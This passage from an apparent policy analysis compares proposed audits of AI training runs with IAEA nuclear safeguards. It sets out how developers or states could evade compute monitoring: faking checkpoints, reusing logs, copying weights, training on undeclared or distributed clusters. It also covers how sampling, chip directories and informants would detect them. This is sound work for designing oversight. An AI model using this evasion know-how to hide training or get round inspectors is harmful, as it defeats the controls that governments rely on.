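A commitment proves that a record has not changed since the developer handed over its fingerprint, but not that the computation took place, because a developer can fill a checkpoint with invented numbers and commit to those. Jin and colleagues check the two separately, matching fingerprints to confirm that the stored record is intact and recomputing a block to confirm that the provider did the work correctly. Their claim elsewhere that the existence of commitments already proves that training occurred is too strong, because no one can tell commitments to invented numbers from commitments to real ones without replaying the segment.

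The timing of the commitment also matters. A developer who commits only after training knows the final weights and can look for a harmless-looking history that leads to them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* describes published attacks of this kind, in which a cheat constructs or reorders batches of data so that each update moves the weights in a chosen direction. This works only if the cheat knows the weights when choosing the batch, and a developer who had to commit to the data before training started would not know them yet.

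This defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training. Choi and colleagues can extend it to a developer who receives data in large instalments and commits to each one before using it, but they have no solution when the data arrive continuously. A commitment also doesn't protect against harmful data that the developer lists openly. Every segment will replay correctly, so the inspector has to find the problem by examining the data.

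### One false step, thousands of true ones

Unlike drums of nuclear material, each segment of a training run depends on the one before it. Falsifying one segment therefore affects every later segment without making any of them look wrong. Similarly, if one line in a bank ledger falsely changes a balance from 500 to 5,000, all the later lines can still add up.

Suppose that at the end of segment 4,000 in a run of 10,000, a developer records weights it has secretly trained on forbidden data in place of the honest result, then trains honestly from there. The next 6,000 segments all build on the forbidden weights, but each replays correctly. Only segment 4,000 fails, because replaying it from its recorded starting weights doesn't produce its recorded final weights.

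| What the developer did | Segments that fail a replay | Chance that 300 replays out of 10,000 include one |
|---|---|---|
| Invented the results of 100 segments | 100 | 95% |
| Invented the results of 10 segments | 10 | 26% |
| Replaced the weights once, then trained honestly | 1 | 3% |

In the last case, the number of defects, D, is one, however much the developer changed. This is a more serious obstacle to copying the IAEA's method than rounding errors, because even exact replay can't detect the defect unless the inspector selects segment 4,000.

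An audit's estimated power therefore depends heavily on what its designers assume about later steps. In simulations of a 200-step run, Xia and colleagues assumed that some changes to the weights would make as many as 47 steps fail. A sample of ten steps would then catch the change 94 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if only one step failed. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 47 is an assumption, and that later steps can be correct even when they start from altered weights.

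The count also depends on where the auditor starts the replay. In another of their tests, the developer saved a checkpoint every five steps and falsified step 7. An auditor who draws step 8, 9 or 10 and starts from the checkpoint after step 5 must replay step 7, and so finds the falsification. An earlier version of the program did not require auditors to start from the last checkpoint, and it accepted false evidence for steps 8 and 10. The requirement raises the number of steps that reveal the falsification when drawn from one to four, but drawing a step after the next checkpoint does not reveal it.

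Jin and colleagues argue that if the client never selects a false block, the damage is confined to that block, because its commitments can no longer change and any further tampering would still be detectable. This is reassuring if the cheat has to tamper repeatedly, as it would to save money by skipping a quarter of the steps, but offers little reassurance if a single replacement is enough to give the model a forbidden ability.

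### Checks on the start and the joins

Sampling is weak against a single replacement, so the inspector needs tests that cover every segment. The record check described earlier compares fingerprints where segments join, which exposes a developer who records the honest end of segment 4,000 and then starts segment 4,001 from different weights. To avoid that mismatch, the developer has to replace the weights inside a segment. The fingerprints then agree, but the weights make an unexplained jump within the segment.

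Choi and colleagues looked for such jumps. They trained a language model with 124 million parameters for 18,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 1,000, and simulated a developer who switches to a different run after the ninth checkpoint. The distance between the weights before and after the switch was far larger than in the other segments. A cheat can hide the jump by inventing checkpoints part of the way between the two runs, so they added a test of the model's memory:

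memorisation = average loss on unseen data − loss on the segment's data

In honest training, this difference was largest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the data, then slowly faded. After the switch, the model showed no sign of memorizing the data listed for the earlier segments. Invented checkpoints also failed the test, even though a chart of the model's overall loss looked normal. Running these checks on 1 per cent of the data from every segment adds about 1.3 per cent to the computation of the original run.

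The distance test partly restores the limit that a can's capacity sets in a nuclear store. Suppose an honest segment moves the weights by about 10 units and the forbidden training has to move them by 200. If the developer made the whole change in one segment, that segment would stand out and the inspector would replay it. If the developer spread the change over 100 segments at 2 units each, none would stand out, but all 100 would fail a replay, and 300 replays would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

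However, the limit holds only for changes that move the weights far. Choi and colleagues could see the effect of adding 5 per cent computer code to one segment of a run on web text, but they expect to miss modest additions to a few segments and small changes that plant a hidden behaviour. The memory test doesn't help with these, because the inspector can't test for documents that the developer never listed. The inspector might therefore miss the 20,000 forbidden documents in the earlier example, which were a fifth of one segment's data.

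The start of the run needs its own check. Shavit points out that a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from random weights that were really the end of the run before. Every short run might then stay below a compute threshold. In the extreme case, the developer presents the finished model as a random starting point and claims to have done no training at all. Statistical tests for randomness are too loose to rule this out, so Choi and colleagues calculate the seed from the data:

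s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the data set, ∘ joins strings together, and r is a short number that lets the developer repeat a run with a different seed. The seed s determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so an inspector can regenerate both and compare them with the developer's. If the developer changes one document, the seed changes, and so do the starting weights and the order of all the data.

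Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so its starting weights can't come from a seed. Jin and colleagues require the provider to publish the base model's fingerprint before signing any contract, when the provider can't yet tailor the model to a particular client. Under an international agreement, the base model would need its own audited log, and so would every model it came from, back to one that started from random weights. Models trained before the agreement would have no such log, so the parties would probably have to register them as they are.

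### Copies

Simultaneous inspections expose borrowing because a drum can't be in two plants at once, but they wouldn't expose a reused training log, because logs can be copied. A company with two identical clusters could train a permitted model on one and a forbidden model on the other, then submit the permitted model's log for both. All the replays would pass, even if inspectors visited both sites on the same day.

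The inspector could not reliably find duplicates by comparing fingerprints across logs, because the same checkpoint has a different fingerprint when it is given a different salt. The inspector might do better to issue a new number for each declared run and require the developer to use it as r in the seed. Two runs would then have different starting weights, and the developer could not fill the second log without doing a second run's worth of training. The inspector could not tell from the number which machines did that training.

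Copying also helps inspectors. Replaying a segment doesn't use it up, so several governments can check the same one independently. An inspector with enough storage could keep an encrypted copy of the whole log, which would stop the developer from hiding a checkpoint by deleting it.

For theft, however, the difference favours the developer. An operator who removes plutonium leaves less behind, but a developer can copy the weights after segment 6,000, train the copy on forbidden data on other chips, and leave the declared log complete and true. The inspector could replay all 10,000 segments without finding a defect, because the log has none. Shavit's chip inspections instead start with weights from a chip's memory and require the owner to produce a log that leads to them. No honest log for the altered copy would comply with the rules, but inspectors would find the copy only if it had been on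 a chip they could examine.

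## Undeclared facilities and undeclared training

A training log is *correct* if everything in it happened as recorded. A developer's declarations are *complete* only if they also include everything the rules require the developer to declare, such as a second run on other machines. Sampling can test only correctness, because an undeclared run cannot be selected.

Baker and colleagues split completeness into two questions. One is whether a declared data centre did undeclared work, which a compute balance can help answer. The other is whether anyone has an undeclared cluster of chips, which inspectors can answer only by searching for one. The IAEA learned in Iraq that inspecting declared material could reveal little about hidden plants.

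### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and confirmed that the reactor fuel Iraq had declared was in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, near the buildings the inspectors had visited.

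Iraq had relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, in which large magnets bend beams of charged uranium so that the lighter and heavier isotopes land in different places. The United States had used this method in the Second World War, then abandoned it as inefficient and published much of the technical detail. Export controls aimed at centrifuge parts were therefore a poor way to detect it. Iraq was also developing centrifuges and had secretly separated a few grams of plutonium.

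Larger samples of the declared fuel would not have exposed any of this. Routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared plants. The IAEA had the right to request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information about where to request one.

### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2, named for its two-year deadline. The IAEA carried out some of the resulting measures, such as taking environmental samples in places inspectors already visited, under its existing agreements. Other measures needed new legal authority, so they went into the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1997. Each state can choose whether to adopt the protocol.

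A state with an Additional Protocol has to declare, in addition to its nuclear material, its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge components, exports of specialised equipment, every building on a nuclear site and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or with as little as two hours if they are already there. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not declared.

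To take such a sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth. A laboratory then searches the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium, some of them about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measures the proportions of their isotopes, which indicate how the material was made. North Korea, for example, declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, but samples that inspectors took in 1992 indicated that it had done so several times. When American satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites, the IAEA asked for a special inspection, and North Korea refused.

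The IAEA now buys commercial satellite images and compares them with what states declare. Its analysts evaluate each state as a whole, combining the images with inspection results, trade data and published research. They look for inconsistencies, such as a factory that makes more centrifuge rotors than the declared plants could use.

The IAEA mostly makes these visits where it has a question to resolve, so they are not a random sample. The protocol does not allow it to check the wider declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

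### Why the broader conclusion has no percentage

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state under safeguards. If a state has no Additional Protocol, the conclusion usually covers only its declared material. If it has one, the IAEA can draw the *broader conclusion* that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, provided it has found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

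Inspectors who check 470 of 12,000 drums can calculate their chance of missing every empty drum if 75 are empty. Nobody can calculate the chance of missing a hidden plant, because there is no list of possible sites, analysts don't choose sites at random, and nobody knows how often an analyst would recognise a disguised plant in an image.

Estimates of the chance that a state has a hidden plant depend heavily on judgement. Suppose the IAEA puts that chance at 5 per cent, and its evaluation would find an existing plant half the time. If the evaluation finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.6 per cent. If the evaluation would find a plant nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.5 per cent. Experts have to estimate both the initial 5 per cent and the detection rate, and reasonable experts could disagree about either by a large factor.

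### Iran since June 2025

Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in 2021, but inspectors kept measuring its declared uranium until Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's last estimate of the highly enriched stock, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025. The agency can't establish the stock's current size, form or location. At 60 per cent enrichment, 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

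The IAEA (2025) told its Board in November that inspectors had returned to many of the sites the June strikes had not hit. The Board then called on Iran to report on its enriched uranium "without delay", according to Iran International's *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says* (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and again damaged nuclear facilities, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports.

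By November 2026, inspectors had not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power plant. Four Western governments told the IAEA's Board that the agency had lacked "continuity of knowledge" of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record of visits, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors rely on an earlier measurement.

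Iran's stated reason for refusing is that talks on inspections can't go ahead while the American president threatens further attacks (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*). Iran also said it remained committed to its safeguards obligations and would resume them fully when conditions allowed.

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

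Iran had declared both the uranium and the plant, whereas Iraq had not declared its programme. But inspectors who can't reach a declared item are no more likely to find a defect in it than in an item missing from the list. The longer inspectors lack access, the more time there is for someone to move the uranium to an undeclared site, so when they return they will have to search for it as well as measure it.

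### A cheater's choice between two routes

Suppose a cheater hides a violation inside the declared run with probability q, and otherwise trains the forbidden model on an undeclared cluster. The overall chance of detection is

q × P(declared) + (1 − q) × P(undeclared)

where P(declared) and P(undeclared) are the chances of detection on each route. Take an audit with a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation in the declared run, and a search with a 10 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster.

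| Probability of using the declared run (q) | Overall detection probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 18.5% |
| 0 | 10% |

More replays would hardly help catch a cheater who uses the declared run one time in ten. Raising P(declared) from 95 to 99 per cent increases the overall probability of detection only from 18.5 to 18.9 per cent, while raising P(undeclared) from 10 to 20 per cent increases it to 27.5 per cent.

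The cheater chooses q, and one who knows both detection probabilities and wants only to avoid getting caught will always use the undeclared cluster, where the chance of detection is 10 per cent. Baker and colleagues similarly reason that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. They add that a cheater may accept more risk on one route because the other costs too much. At their figure of $30,000 per Nvidia H100, 5,000 chips would cost $150 million, which might put off a small company but not a government.

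A cheater could also split the forbidden training between declared and hidden machines, keeping each part too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest designing each check to detect half the amount that matters. If that amount is 10²⁵ operations, at least 5 × 10²⁴ must take place on either the declared machines or the hidden ones.

The formula also helps in deciding how to divide spending between replays and the search for hidden clusters. If 100 of 10,000 segments are false, an inspector must replay 296 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, but only 11 to have a 10 per cent chance. If the search had a 10 per cent chance of success, the other 285 replays would not add any risk to the cheater's best option, which would be to use a hidden cluster. Cutting them all would be unwise, because cheating in the declared run costs less and would become more tempting. But a negotiator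 who wanted to raise confidence beyond 95 per cent would do better to spend the money on the search.

Nuclear inspectors often get two chances to catch the same violation, because a state that diverts spent fuel also needs a hidden plant to extract the plutonium. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of noticing the missing fuel and an independent 20 per cent chance of finding the plant, they have a 60 per cent chance of catching the state. A developer who hides forbidden data in a declared run needs no second facility, but one who trains on an undeclared cluster needs a supply of chips, which inspectors can look for.

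### A directory of chips

Shavit's plan starts in the chip factories, where an international consortium would monitor production lines and follow each wafer through cutting and packaging to the buyer. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make the type of chip used for efficient training, with features of 14 nanometres or smaller. If chips disappeared on the way to the buyer, the last holder would be responsible. A *chip directory* would record each chip's owner by serial number, and owners would report every sale or loss.

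Inspectors would then draw chips at random from the directory. They could visit the data centre, or have the owner remove the server's storage and send the server to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number to confirm that the owner still had the chip, and look for signs of tampering. They would also read the weight fingerprints saved by the chip, and the owner would have to match these fingerprints with a training log.

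To catch a run with probability p, inspectors have to check s chips in each period of Tₘ days:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × Tₘ / T

C is the number of chips in the directory, a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and f is the average number of copies a chip saves per day. H is the amount of computing done past the legal threshold, so the guarantee applies to runs of at least twice the threshold.

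In the equation, H/(aT) is the number of chips the run needs. For a run of about 10²⁵ operations on H100 chips over a year, that is 314. If the directory lists 100,000 chips, a random draw has a 0.314 per cent chance of picking one of the 314. A chip that saves a copy every ten days on average has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one after 30 days. Each inspection therefore has a 0.298 per cent chance of finding evidence, and it takes 771 inspections over the year, or about 63 every 30 days, to have a 90 per cent chance of finding evidence at least once.

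| Size of run | Operations (H) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM, a 2022 Google model | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion parameters | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

When the run uses only a small share of the chips, the equation reduces to a rule of thumb:

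inspections per year ≈ 2.42 × (operations all the chips could do in a year) / H

The factor 2.42 is ln(10) divided by 0.95. The formula does not include the length of the run, because a developer who uses fewer chips for longer also goes through more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that lengthening a run improves the chance of escaping detection by less than 5 per cent.

Shavit assumed a hypothetical 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

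Shavit's 10 million was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but the number of chips has grown quickly since then. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Even if shipments stayed at that rate, Nvidia would have shipped 10 million between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2025. Many of these chips were slower than Shavit assumed, since only about 0.5 million of those shipped in 2023 were H100s, with another 1.5 to 2 million H100s expected in 2024.

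Under the rule of thumb, the workload depends on total computing power, not the number of chips. Shavit's hypothetical stock is equivalent to 30 million H100s. If the world's chips were equivalent to 100 million H100s, the same guarantee would require about 770 inspectors. Lowering H to 10²⁴, the limit in the draft treaty on superintelligence, would require about 2,300 inspectors even with the smaller stock. Governments could afford an agency that large if they wanted the agreement.

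A more serious difficulty is that the directory is a declaration too, so inspectors can't sample a chip that it doesn't list. Shavit's plan replaces the search for hidden training runs with a search for missing chips, and then with monitoring a small number of factories, which is much easier. But the directory would have to be extremely accurate. If it accounted for 99.9 per cent of 4 million chips, 4,000 would still be missing. If those were all H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, they could carry out 10²⁵ operations in 72 days.

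The plan's guarantee also would not cover every listed chip. Some do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no reliable way to distinguish this work from training. Until someone finds one, owners would have to exempt some chips from saving copies.

### What a hidden cluster gives away

Inspectors can look for other evidence in case some chips are missing from the directory. The table compares the main kinds with isotopic traces, which have no close counterpart in AI.

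| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | Chips that vanish between factory and owner | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Electricity use | Large clusters that run day and night | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Heat | Cooling at an undeclared site | The owner can disguise the site or put it underground or underwater |
| Satellite images | New buildings and power lines | Small clusters fit inside ordinary buildings |
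| Staff who report violations | Any violation that needs many people | A small, loyal team |
| Isotopic traces (nuclear only) | Past enrichment or plutonium separation | Inspectors have to reach the place |

An enrichment plant can leave particles on walls and floors for years, but a chip keeps no similar trace of training once its owner has copied the weights elsewhere and wiped its memory. Shavit's design would create such a trace by having chips save copies of the weights, but it would work only on chips built or adapted to do this.

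*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as ready to use for coarse detection of large clusters, and adds that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. It also warns that no published study gives a false alarm rate, which regulators would need before acting on a reading. Its example of a recognisable power profile is BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kWh a day. That averages only 150 kilowatts, which hardly stands out on a national grid.

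Scher and Thiergart doubt that electricity use would reveal the sites that matter. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, and a government could also draw on military power sources such as naval reactors. They estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, so the same computing power would need only about 1.5 megawatts three years later. They also think a government could hide the extra cooling.

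The two assessments concern sites of different sizes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Heat and power could help inspectors find a cluster of 100,000 chips. But 5,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their maximum speed could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 58 days. With a threshold that low, inspectors would need to find clusters that Scher and Thiergart expect a state could hide. Baker and colleagues also treat images and electricity as supplements, because a determined state could get around them.

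They put more weight on people who might report a violation. The credits for GPT-4 list 85 core contributors and 287 contributors in all, excluding Microsoft's staff, and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254. If each person independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 57 per cent with 85 people and 94 per cent with 287. But a state would choose its team for loyalty. If it used 20 people who each had a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 2 per cent.

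Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. Baker and colleagues call them the simplest methods to start with, but consider their effectiveness unclear. They want inspectors to meet employees regularly in person, show them some of their employer's claims in confidence, and perhaps offer rewards. They also expect the number of potential informants to fall as AI systems take over engineers' work. Developers could train those systems to refuse to help with violations, and even to report them, but somebody could remove that training, and whoever did so would then know about the violation too.

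National intelligence agencies would also look for violations. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies. The inspected state may resent this. Liechtenstein reports that Iran complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA had to keep its own information confidential. An AI inspectorate that relied on paid informants could expect similar complaints, and might lose access to the declared sites as a result.

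### Decentralised training and chips already sold

Developers usually train a large model in one data centre or a few, because the chips must constantly exchange data. Scher and Thiergart expect this to change. In their example, a state divides 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000 and pays perhaps 30 per cent more for the run, which it could easily afford. They conclude that inspectors should track chips instead of data centres, and may have to monitor quite small sites.

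Splitting a cluster costs the state money and leaves it with 20 sites to hide. If inspectors had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each site, they would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the chance per site were 1 per cent, this would fall to 18 per cent. A state gains from splitting only if small sites are much harder to find than a large one.

Baker and colleagues agree that decentralised training makes satellite images and site inspections less effective. They are more hopeful about tracking chips and talking to staff, which don't depend on the size of a site. They see a greater threat in training spread over thousands of consumer devices, which a directory of data-centre chips would not include. This would resemble Iraq's use of an old enrichment method that nobody was watching for. Such training is still inefficient, partly because consumer chips exchange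 data slowly. Shavit puts the rate at 64 gigabytes a second for a gaming card and 900 for an H100. Baker and colleagues add that such a network would involve many people, any of whom might reveal it.

Chips already sold are a problem for every version of the plan. In 2023 Shavit wrote that hundreds of thousands were in use without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to adapt or even locate them. Inspectors cannot reliably detect training runs small enough to be done on these chips alone. By 2025 the problem was much larger. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing just 4 million chips would cost $120 billion.

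Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could trace the location and owner of many existing chips, and could attach monitoring devices to them instead of replacing them. They want governments to start tracking resales immediately. They point out that inspectors, if governments let them in, could count the chips in known data centres and install cameras without waiting for new technology.

Newer chips could also report their own location. Trusted servers would send a chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 km of the server. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and replies from elsewhere. More ambitious features, such as a tamper-resistant counter of every operation, are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four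 years for development and another four years before enough chips have them. Chips sold before the features are ready will add to the stock that lacks them.

Shavit expects older chips to matter less as new ones get faster, but better algorithms also let old chips do more. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that estimate, 5,000 unregistered chips could do after two years what would have taken 45,000 at the start.
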